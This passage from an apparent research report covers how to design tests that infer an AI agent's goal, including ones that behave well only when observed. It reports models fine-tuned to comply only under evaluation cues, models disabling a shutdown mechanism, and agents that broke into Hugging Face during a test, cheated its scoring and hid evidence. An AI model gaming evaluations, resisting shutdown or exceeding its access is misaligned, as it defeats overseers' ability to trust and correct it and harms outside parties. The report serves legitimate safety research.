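Pukelsheim and Rosenberger trace the idea to a 1971 paper by Stigler and give an example. An experimenter expects a quadratic curve to fit the data but wants to be able to detect a cubic term. The best design for estimating the quadratic puts a third of the observations at each of −1, 0 and 1, but it has zero efficiency for the cubic term and so cannot detect one. Requiring 50% efficiency for the cubic term lowers the efficiency for the quadratic only to 94%.

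A design that maximises a weighted sum of criteria is called a compound design. Cook and Wong showed in 1994 that constrained and compound designs are equivalent for two criteria, and Clyde and Chaloner (1996) extended the result. As Cheng and Yang (2019), in *On multiple-objective optimal designs*, state it, a design w solves the constrained problem if and only if there are nonnegative weights u_i such that:

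- w maximises Φ₀ + Σ u_i · Φ_i;
- w meets every floor;
- u_i is zero for every floor that w exceeds.

The theorem requires the criteria to be concave and smooth, and at least one design to meet all the floors.

Floors are easier to choose than weights, despite the equivalence. Cheng and Yang argue that a floor has a clear interpretation, while weights generally have no meaningful one. In Pukelsheim and Rosenberger's example, the 50% floor corresponds to a weight of only 7.4% on the criterion for the cubic term, which an experimenter would be unlikely to guess. They also warn that scaling is the most sensitive issue when an experimenter combines criteria. A floor avoids this problem because the experimenter can set it in the criterion's own units.

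The running example shows a further limit of the equivalence. Suppose the observer maximises the prior-weighted average subject to a floor on how well the tests separate goals 1 and 4. Whatever the floor's height, the corresponding weight on that pair is about 47 times its prior weight. At that weight, every division of the runs between tests A and C gives the same weighted average, so only the floor determines how many runs test C gets.

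When the scores are concave but not linear, the weights help compute the design. Searching a grid of weights is slow, since four objectives and steps of 0.01 give more than 170,000 combinations. Cheng and Yang instead start with no floors in force, then try each floor alone, then larger combinations, until the design meets every floor. They find each weight by repeatedly halving an interval, which works because raising the weight on a criterion never lowers its score. For goals with fixed predictions, a linear programme finds the constrained design directly.

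### What a floor costs

If the agent has goal 1, four runs of test C provide on average about 7 nats of evidence against goal 4, which is odds of about 1,000 to 1. That leaves 96 runs of a 100-run budget for other purposes. If an agent with goal 4 took the coin in test C with probability 0.8 instead of 0.1, the same assurance would take about 188 runs, more than the whole budget. The number of runs needed to meet a floor depends on how differently an agent with the dangerous goal would behave in the available tests, not on the goal's prior.

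An observer should set such a floor in nats or runs rather than as an efficiency. A 50% efficiency floor for goals 1 and 4 would take 50 of the 100 runs, far more than the observer needs. But a floor in nats makes the best shares depend on the budget, because four runs are 4% of a 100-run budget and 40% of a ten-run budget.

The figure of 1,000 to 1 is also only an average. An agent with goal 1 has a 66% chance of taking all four coins, which gives odds of 6,561 to 1, and a 29% chance of missing one, which gives odds of 81 to 1. With eight runs of test C, the chance that the odds exceed 1,000 to 1 rises to 96%.

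The observer can limit the opposite error, passing a dangerous agent, by requiring enough evidence before accepting the agent as harmless. Kartik and colleagues prove that if an observer accepts a hypothesis only when the evidence for it reaches t nats, the chance of wrongly accepting it is at most e^(−t), whichever tests the observer ran. With goal 4 as the only rival, a threshold of 6.9 nats keeps the chance of passing a dangerous agent to about 0.1% or less. Adding runs makes it easier for a harmless agent to pass without weakening this limit.

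A floor does not improve the criterion that distributes the remaining runs. The prior-weighted average would put all 96 of them in test A, although a few are enough to settle the question about goal 2. If the observer instead reserves four runs each for tests A and C and gives the other 92 to test B, the average odds for goal 1 are about 1,000 to 1 against goals 2 and 4, and 29 to 1 against goal 3. The max-min design for 100 runs gave about 34 to 1 against all three. Accepting slightly weaker evidence between goals 1 and 3, which are nearly indistinguishable, therefore gives much stronger evidence against goals 2 and 4.

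Floors have an older counterpart in decision theory, where the risk of a rule is its expected loss in a given state of the world. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed minimising the average risk under a guessed prior while capping the maximum risk at a set amount above the lowest achievable. *Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (2026) describes an equivalent problem, which is to mix some extra probability into the prior, distribute it in the least favourable way, and choose the best rule for the result. If the cap applies to one named hypothesis, as in *Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation* (2022), the extra probability goes to that hypothesis. A cap on the risk under goal 4 therefore works like a higher prior for goal 4, but the observer need not believe that goal 4 is more likely.

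### Choosing tests for the decision

Weights and floors both require the observer to judge how much evidence to collect for each pair. The observer can instead write down the loss from each decision and choose the tests that lead to the best decisions. In the next table, the observer must either deploy the agent without supervision or retrain it, and retraining always has a loss of one unit. The regret of a decision is its loss minus the loss of the best decision for the same goal.

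| Goal hypothesis | Loss if deployed | Loss if retrained | Regret if deployed | Regret if retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Get the coin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Reach the right-hand end | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3. Get any round yellow object | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Get the coin only when observed | 41 | 1 | 40 | 0 |

For a given goal, the expected regret is the chance that the observer makes the wrong decision, multiplied by the regret of that decision. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recommends this measure over conventional hypothesis tests, which limit the chance of one kind of error without considering how bad that error would be.

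The Bayes risk of a design is the smallest average loss that any decision rule can achieve using the design's results, with each goal weighted by its prior. Using regret instead of loss subtracts the same constant from every design's risk, so the ranking doesn't change. The minimax-regret criterion uses no priors. It takes the largest regret each rule could have under any of the goals, and scores the design by the smallest of these values. The rules considered include those that sometimes choose at random.

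| Design for ten runs | Bayes risk (as regret) | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| All in test A | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| All in test B | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| All in test C | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Five each of A and C | 0.024 | 0.075 |
| Four of A and six of C | 0.042 | 0.053 |

If the observer can use only one test, test A gives the lowest Bayes risk. Before any test, retraining is the better decision, with an average regret of 0.60 because there is a 60% chance that the agent could safely have been deployed. Once test A has ruled out goal 2, deployment has a lower average regret of about 0.40, all of it from goal 4. Test C alone cannot change the decision, because goal 2 is too probable for the observer to risk deployment.

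Minimax regret favours test C. Goals 1 and 4 lead to the same results in test A, so any rule based on that test must deploy agents with those two goals equally often. The best rule deploys one in 41 of them, which gives a regret of 40/41 for both goals. Test C separates goals 1 and 4, so the worst remaining confusion involves goal 2. The best rule then deploys one in four of the agents that appear safe, with a regret of 0.75. Test B has little value under either criterion, because goals 1 and 3 call for the same decision.

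Under both criteria, however, dividing the runs between tests A and C is far better than using either alone. Of all divisions of ten runs, the five-and-five split has the lowest Bayes risk and the four-and-six split has the lowest maximum regret. If the regret from deploying an agent with goal 4 rises tenfold to 400, the best split under Bayes risk moves only from five and five to four and six. Optimizing a linear average cannot produce this small adjustment, because the average scores each run separately, whereas the decision to deploy requires evidence against both goals.

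Minimising the worst loss, rather than the worst regret, would make all the tests useless. The loss from retraining is never more than one unit, but if an agent has goal 4, any rule that sometimes deploys it has a higher expected loss. The rule with the smallest worst-case loss is therefore to retrain every agent, whatever it does in the tests. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) finds the same problem in policy evaluation, where the worst-case criterion leads to never approving a policy. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), the statistician Leonard Savage called this criterion "ultrapessimistic". Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, avoids the problem because it also counts needlessly retraining a good agent as a mistake.

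The choice between Bayes risk and minimax regret depends largely on whether the observer trusts the priors. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, find the Bayesian approach compelling when a credible prior exists, but think one is often lacking in practice. They choose the size of a medical trial so that the maximum regret is at most a chosen ε. In the running example, an ε of 0.05 requires 11 runs. The method also avoids using runs on differences that hardly matter, because if two options differ in value by at most ε, choosing the worse one loses at most ε.

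Computing either criterion exactly means considering every possible set of results. *Optimal Bayesian Design for Model Discrimination via Classification* (Hainy, Price and colleagues, 2018) estimates the Bayes risk by simulation instead. For each design, the method simulates data from all the models, trains a classifier to recognise which model produced the data, and counts the classifier's mistakes. The paper mainly treats all mistakes as equally serious, but notes that a table of losses could replace the count. The method needs no formula for the probability of the results, so an observer who can train fresh agents on each candidate goal could use it, although training enough of them may take a lot of computation.

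### Inflated costs

One objection to all these methods is that an observer can imagine a danger as terrible as they like. If the assumed harm has no limit, any imagined danger might take all the test runs. The objection applies to a fixed linear average, which assigns every run to test C once L exceeds 39.

The objection is much weaker when the observer stops testing once the evidence is strong enough. Naghshvar and Javidi (2012), in *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing*, prove that the expected total loss from testing and mistakes grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the penalty for a wrong answer. The priors also affect this loss through the logarithms of their ratios. In the running example, each coin in test C multiplies the odds against goal 4 by 9, so if missing that goal becomes a thousand times as harmful, the observer needs about four more runs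 of test C.

This reply works best for dangers that are easy to detect. If goal 4 changed the chance of taking the coin only from 0.9 to 0.8, the same thousandfold increase would require about 188 more runs. Exaggeration can also affect the decision instead of the tests. With the loss table above and ten runs, no result could justify deployment if the regret from goal 4 exceeded about 18 billion units. The observer would then retrain the agent without testing it, and might discard a good agent because of an exaggerated regret.

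### Long lists of dangers

Another objection to floors is that they can leave no runs for more probable goals. If each dangerous goal needs four runs of its own test, 25 such goals use up a budget of 100 runs.

Often, though, one test can meet the floors for many goals. Twenty goals that all lead to misbehaviour when the agent seems to be alone, each as visibly as goal 4, can share the same four runs of test C. If the twenty are equally probable and the observer wants odds of 1,000 to 1 against all of them together, odds of 20,000 to 1 against each are enough. That takes about 3 more nats, which raises the number of runs from four to six. Dangerous goals use up the budget when they require many different tests.

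The definition of a goal hypothesis also limits the list, because it excludes vague fears that predict no particular behaviour. If the budget is still too small for the remaining floors, the linear programme has no solution, and the observer learns this before the first run. The observer must then find a test that covers several dangers, add more runs, or lower some of the floors. Bayes risk can help decide which floors to lower, since it accounts for both the probability of each goal and the harm it would do.

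### Goals that imitate the intended one

No choice of weights, floors or losses can help if an agent with a dangerous goal behaves exactly like one with the intended goal in every available test. Santos-Grueiro proves that the two goals then give the same probability to every possible set of results, so no rule based on those results can tell the goals apart better than chance.

Such agents are easy to make. Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to make a version of the language model Llama-3.2-3B that complied when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation, but behaved differently in contexts that had the same meaning without those signs.

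The criteria differ in whether they reveal that the tests can't separate two goals. Suppose an agent with goal 4 always recognises test C and takes the coin as often as one with goal 1. An averaged criterion gives this pair a score of zero and uses the runs to separate other pairs. A floor on the pair shows that a test is missing, because no design can meet it. Under minimax regret, the lowest regret the observer can guarantee stays at 0.98 for every design. Under Bayes risk, the observer still deploys after enough coins in test A if the regret from goal 4 is 40, but retrains if it is above 60. The observer can use decision losses to judge whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable, but not to identify the agent's goal.

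Santos-Grueiro stresses that the theorem does not make behavioural tests uninformative. They can still find failures and rule out other goals. The observer can also make imitation harder by removing the cues that distinguish a test from real use. If an agent is equally likely to be in either situation, and its cues provide I nats of information about which one it is in, then

V ≤ √(2 · I)

Here V is the most that the probability of any behaviour differs between tests and use. A cue that is right 90% of the time provides 0.368 nats of information, so V could be as large as 0.86. If the observer weakens the cue until it is right only 60% of the time, it provides 0.020 nats and V is at most 0.20. An agent that takes the coin in 90% of such tests must take it at least 70% of the time in comparable real situations. But a difference of 20 percentage points could still be disastrous if a single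 failure does great harm.

An agent that can recognise a test will not necessarily behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found the two only weakly connected in openly available language models, although it examined the change in behaviour in depth for just one model. This is some reason to think perfect imitation is less common than recognition, but it does not protect an observer against an agent that does imitate.

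The observer can also look for evidence inside the agent. *AuditBench* (2026) tested this approach on 56 language models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour that it did not disclose when asked. An automated investigator used various tools to look for the behaviours. Tools that examine a model's internal workings sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only query the model. The most effective of these used other models to generate diverse prompts.

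## Experiments on inferring the goals of artificial agents

Most experiments on choosing queries to infer a goal come from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward function from behaviour. The goal usually belongs to a person whom a robot must serve, and a program simulates that person's choices. The problem has the same form as testing an agent, because each candidate reward function is a goal hypothesis and each question or demonstration is a run. Experiments from before 2025 used small artificial worlds and are now mainly of historical interest, but they include most of the direct comparisons between ways of combining hypotheses. They provide evidence about two failures: stalling, where the method keeps assigning runs to a question that they cannot settle or that does not matter, and neglect, where it assigns no runs to an improbable but important hypothesis.

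### Average information about a million rewards

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) considered a designer who cannot write down the right reward function but can say which of several is best. One task was to choose among 100 flights with 20 features each, and the other was to move around a 10 × 10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. A million candidate reward functions were equally probable at first. In each of 20 rounds, the program offered a small set of reward functions and a simulated designer picked the one that led to the best behaviour.

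The program chose the set with the largest expected information gain, which Box–Hill approximates. A choice between two options provides at most ln 2 nats of information, so identifying one reward among a million takes at least 20 such questions. With five options per question, nine questions might be enough.

The baselines were random questions and one question that listed every candidate. In a smaller version with 10,000 candidates, after as few as five rounds, even small random questions led to better behaviour in new environments than the full list did. The full list reveals only which behaviour is best in the training environment, so repeating it soon stops helping. A small question can make the designer compare two bad options, such as an overnight flight for $6 and a daytime flight for $8. Choosing questions by information gain worked far better than choosing them at random, especially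 in later rounds, when few random questions addressed the remaining uncertainty. These results concern stalling but leave neglect untested, because no candidate began with a lower probability than the others.

Information gain equals the entropy of the answer minus the average entropy that would remain if the observer knew the true reward. Leaving out the second term can stop all learning. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) tested a 2023 rule that selects demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. Their grid contained a "jail" with no exit. All actions there are equally good, so the expert acts at random, and the 2023 rule selected only demonstrations from the jail. With either of two rules based on information gain, the observer learned the best behaviour within ten demonstrations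 in all 16 versions of the problem.

The running example would have the same problem if the observer added a test in which every goal gives the coin a probability of 0.5. The outcome would have an entropy of 0.693 nats, higher than test A's 0.678, but would provide no information about the agent's goal.

Bajgar and colleagues also prove a limit on how many demonstrations one of their rules needs to learn sufficiently reliable behaviour. The limit exists because the initial uncertainty is finite and, until the behaviour is reliable enough, some demonstration always provides at least a minimum amount of information. However, the limit is very loose. For 100 states, four actions, a nearly optimal expert (β = 4), a discount factor of 0.9 and tolerances of 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations, while a variant of the rule needed about 50 in their experiment on a grid of that size.

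In a workshop paper, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm learned more per query from whole demonstrations than from single actions. But it learned at least as much from the same number of actions when each came from a separately chosen state. An observer who can easily set up situations may therefore do better with many short tests than with a few long ones.

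### Tail risk

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose questions by how badly the robot's current plan might turn out. Their method samples reward functions according to their current probabilities and calculates how much the plan would lose under each one from every possible starting state. For each state, it takes a high percentile of these losses, known as the value-at-risk, and it asks the expert what to do in the state where this value is highest. The experiments mostly used the 95th percentile.

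The main task was to cross an 8 × 8 grid whose squares had 48 features with unknown weights. The samples represented a continuum of hypotheses. The method reduced losses faster than asking random questions or using a rule based on the entropy of the expert's actions. In one setting, random questions needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss below 0.01. When the expert criticised the robot's behaviour instead of demonstrating, a rule based on information gain did better per question but took 866 seconds per round, compared with 0.01 seconds for value-at-risk.

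The value-at-risk rule can avoid some unhelpful queries. In one example, the entropy rule led to two queries about squares from which the robot could not avoid a certain feature, while the value-at-risk rule led to only one, because a better estimate of that feature would not have changed the plan.

However, a percentile can be unaffected by the size of an improbable danger. With the losses from the previous section, the 95th percentile of the regret from deploying the agent is 3 before any test, which is the regret for goal 2. It stays at 3 whether the loss from deploying an agent with goal 4 is 40 units or 40 million. After two coins in test A, goals 2 and 4 together have a probability of about 2.4%, so the 95th percentile falls to zero, and an observer who stops there never runs test C. The 99th percentile is still 40, so an observer who uses it continues testing.

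Bajgar and colleagues later compared value-at-risk with information gain. They performed about equally well on 8 × 8 grids where the robot could start anywhere. On 10 × 10 grids with two possible starting squares, the best rule prioritized information about costly mistakes and gave more weight to squares that the robot would visit often. It brought the loss to zero by the 50th demonstration, well ahead of value-at-risk. A high loss from one starting square may come from a mistake much later on the route, in which case asking about the starting square is the wrong choice.

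### Worst-case regret

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, assigned no probabilities to the hypotheses. They generated random decision problems with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The program started with only a range for each reward, and every combination of values within the ranges was a hypothesis. It calculated the plan with the smallest maximum regret, then queried whether one of the rewards was above the middle of its range. To choose which reward to query, it multiplied the width of each reward's range by how often its plan, or the rival plan against which it had the most regret, would collect that reward.

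The maximum regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, which proves the program had found an optimal plan. Yet the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width. Always halving the widest range reduced their total width to 15.6% of the original but lowered the regret more slowly.

The main baseline maximised the worst-case reward, which is a different criterion from maximising the smallest pair score. Both methods were also tested on dividing computing resources between two servers, a problem with 900 combinations of state and action. Minimising regret brought regret almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12% of the combinations, while the baseline's questions covered 68%.

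A worst-case criterion can still make progress when two rewards are nearly indistinguishable, if it measures regret rather than separation. The method also cannot ignore a reward just because it is improbable. But it treats every answer as correct, so a single wrong answer can exclude the true reward.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, allowed for wrong answers. A simulated user repeatedly chose between two paths for a car or a mobile robot. If r(i, j) is the regret from following the best path for hypothesis i when j is true, their program looked for the pair of hypotheses with the largest value of

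P_i · P_j · [r(i, j) + r(j, i)]

It then showed the user the best path for each. The program weights each pair by the product of its probabilities, as Box–Hill does, but acts on the highest-scoring pair instead of summing over all pairs.

For the driving tasks, the program used 200 sampled hypotheses, or 40,000 ordered pairs. The baseline chose questions to reduce uncertainty about how the user weighted the features of a path. The two methods did about equally well with four features, but with more features the baseline's median path error was still about 0.05 after ten questions, while the regret method's was close to zero after eight. In the mobile robot task, which had 19 weights to learn, the regret method found the right path in nearly all trials after five questions, but the baseline's mean error was still about 0.15 after eight. Both methods were equally poor at estimating the weights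 there. Many different weights lead to the same path, so an answer can narrow down the weights a good deal without improving the robot's behaviour.

With the losses from the previous section, this rule starts with test A because goals 1 and 2 score 0.5 × 0.39 × 4 = 0.78, while goals 1 and 4 score 0.5 × 0.01 × 41 = 0.205. One coin in test A reverses the order, so the observer runs test C next. Goals 1 and 3 always score zero. The rule avoids stalling and neglect here, but it still discounts improbable goals. If goal 4 had a prior of one in a million, test C would come first only if the goal's regret were at least about 1.6 million units.

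*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposed a max-min version of information gain. The learner doesn't know in advance what the answer will be, so it chooses the kind of feedback with the largest worst-case gain.

### Choosing the environment

Better questions do not help if the environment cannot reveal the goal. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration by solving

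max over T of min over π of E_R[V*(R, T) − V^π(R, T)]

In environment T, a plan π earns V^π(R, T) under reward R, and the most that any plan could earn is V*(R, T). The plan's regret is the difference, V*(R, T) − V^π(R, T). For each environment, the learner finds the plan with the lowest expected regret, and it then chooses the environment where that lowest value is highest. Kleine Buening and colleagues call this a maximin criterion, but it averages regret over the reward hypotheses, so an improbable reward has little influence.

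In the first experiment, an expert walked to the nearest of three goal squares in a maze while avoiding lava, and the learner could move the obstacles. After three mazes with two demonstrations each, the learner had located all three goals and all the strips of lava. Learning from one fixed maze or from random mazes did not reveal all three goals. In the fixed maze, the expert always went to the same goal, much as the CoinRun agent always went right in training. Some of the random mazes had no solution, so the learner got no information from them.

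The second experiment used a continuous maze and three simulated bodies that learn to move. The learner saw 50 demonstrations and chose among 20 environments. The researchers then trained a new agent on the estimated reward and tested it in ten unfamiliar environments. They scored performance on a scale where 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the expert's performance.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One fixed environment |
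|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Varying the environment helped in every task. Because the standard errors were as large as 13 points, choosing the environment deliberately helped clearly only in the maze and possibly in Swimmer. In Swimmer, programs that simply copied the expert's actions did better still. In the maze, more demonstrations in one fixed environment brought no significant improvement, but when the learner kept changing the environment, its score in the practice environments rose to about 65 after 25 demonstrations.

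For these larger tasks, the learner's hypotheses were single reward estimates, one from each environment it had already used. It therefore compared at most nine hypotheses, which might not have included a rare but dangerous reward.

### Testing explanations of a language model's behaviour

No published study appears to have compared max-min with averaged criteria for choosing tests of trained agents' goals. The comparisons above all used people's goals, mostly with simulated answers. Studies of language-model agents in 2025 and 2026 have tested a few rival explanations at a time, using tests the researchers chose by judgement.

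*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case that Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated. Models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed not to. Self-preservation could explain this, but so could confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the investigators told the models that the shutdown instruction took priority, the behaviour disappeared. This one test separated the explanations well because only confusion predicts that result.

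Other explanations are harder to tell apart. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated test environments as puzzles that called for unconventional solutions, or as simulations without consequences in which it should play along. Both explanations predict that the model will misbehave in an artificial test and behave better in real use, so the available tests may barely distinguish them.

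*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) changes one feature of the test at a time. The agent has a goal, a simulated mailbox and the option to refuse. In the first version, the agent sees the relevant messages and a note that names a harmful action as the only way to preserve its goal. The second version removes the note, so the agent must work out the action itself. In the third, the agent must also open the messages. An agent that does harm only in the first version may not have found the harmful option in the other two, so its harmless behavior there is weak evidence that its goal is harmless.

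*Model Incrimination* provides six environments in which models behave in worrying ways, so that researchers can practise finding the cause. Its protocol begins with a list of possible explanations. *Why did my model do that?* points out that it matters which explanation is right, because a scheming model and a confused one need different remedies. However, the environments can themselves be misleading, and *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that they can be contrived in many ways.

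### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported that the agents' goal was to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, later concluded instead that their goal was to understand how the test's scoring program worked, according to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

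The order of events helps separate these explanations. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, and that they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats. Agents that only wanted the answers would have had little reason to do this. But the motives can overlap, since an agent might want a genuine answer to make a cheat look convincing.

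About 700 agents took part in the attack, but they provide less evidence than 700 independent runs would, because they shared a message board with more than 70,000 messages and one agent's idea could have spread to the others. Of the transcripts that the investigators examined, 7% were fake, so the likelihood of each record has to allow for forgery. The agents may not all have had the same goal. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes one that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

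A hypothesis about these agents' goals has to include their beliefs. LaNeave notes that the agents tried to hide evidence from a check that did not exist. An agent that wants a high score and an agent that wants to avoid punishment might therefore have studied the scoring program the same way.

Further tests would need a copy of the evaluation with no connection to outside systems. The table lists three possibilities and the criterion that would probably favour each.

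| Test | Explanations it separates | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agents the scoring program but not the answers | Learning how the scoring works; obtaining the answers | Box–Hill and other averages weighted by probability |
| Show the agents that nothing checks for cheating | Raising the score; avoiding punishment | Max-min on pair scores |
| Offer the same opportunities in a task without a score | Any aim connected with the evaluation; a wider aim of gaining access | Loss-weighted criteria and floors |

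The first test suits Box–Hill because both explanations are plausible and should lead to very different behaviour. Agents that want to understand the scoring could stop searching, while agents that want the answers would continue. The second test might change behaviour only a little. If it lowered the chance of further tampering from 0.9 to 0.8 for agents that fear punishment, that pair of explanations would resemble goals 1 and 3, and max-min would give it nearly all the runs. Max-min on efficiencies would spread the runs more evenly. The third test concerns an explanation that is probably wrong but would be serious if true, so a criterion based only on probabilities might never select it.

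OpenAI describes a related difficulty it met when running tests designed by the safety organisation Apollo Research. A model may correctly recognise that a test is about alignment but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following every instruction. It might then follow a dangerous instruction to try to do what its developers want, while another model follows it because of its own harmful goal. An observer could tell both models what the grader really rewards. The mistaken model should then refuse, but a model hiding its own goal might refuse too. If both always refused, the observer would need a different test to distinguish them.

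### What the observer must estimate first

To apply any of these criteria, the observer must first predict how likely each action in each test would be under each hypothesis. The simulated experiments largely avoided this problem. In the study by Mindermann and colleagues, for example, the simulated designer made mistakes at exactly the rate the learner assumed. Wilde and colleagues, however, deliberately gave the user a different model of mistakes from the learner's, and their method still worked well.

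For a language-model agent, the observer could calculate the probabilities from a reward with the usual exponential formula. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) recommends using inverse reinforcement learning to examine what such models have learned to value, but Arghal and colleagues doubt that its assumptions hold for these agents. The observer could also tell a model to act as if it had a certain goal, but *Instrumental Choices* (2026) treats such role-play as a confound, because a model playing a character may not behave like one that has the goal. A third option is to train a copy of the model on each goal. Distinguishing a chance of 0.9 from one of 0.8 by three standard errors then takes about 225 runs of each copy.

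Small errors in the assumed probabilities matter most for pairs of goals that are nearly indistinguishable. If an agent with goal 3 takes the coin in test B with probability 0.85 instead of the assumed 0.8, separating goal 3 from goal 1 takes about 420 runs instead of 126, and test B's share under max-min rises from 97% to 99%. An equal error in test A, with a probability of 0.15 instead of 0.1 for goal 2, raises the number of runs only from 2.6 to 3.3.

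Rates from published safety tests are a poor substitute for these estimates. Anthropic warns that the rates it reports come from a search for failures, often in scenarios tailored to particular models. A difference between two models' rates may only mean that the search missed the right scenario for one of them. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges the same criticism and adds that worrying behaviour is often compatible with harmless explanations. Box–Hill and Bayes risk also need a prior probability for each explanation, which such rates cannot provide.

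The agent may not have a stable goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of reasoning models into a systematic part and a random part. A wrong goal should produce mostly systematic errors, while incoherent behaviour should produce mostly random ones. The observer can include incoherence as a rival hypothesis with free parameters, like the no-goal hypothesis in the first section. To measure the random part, and so how consistent the agent is, the observer has to run at least some tests more than once.
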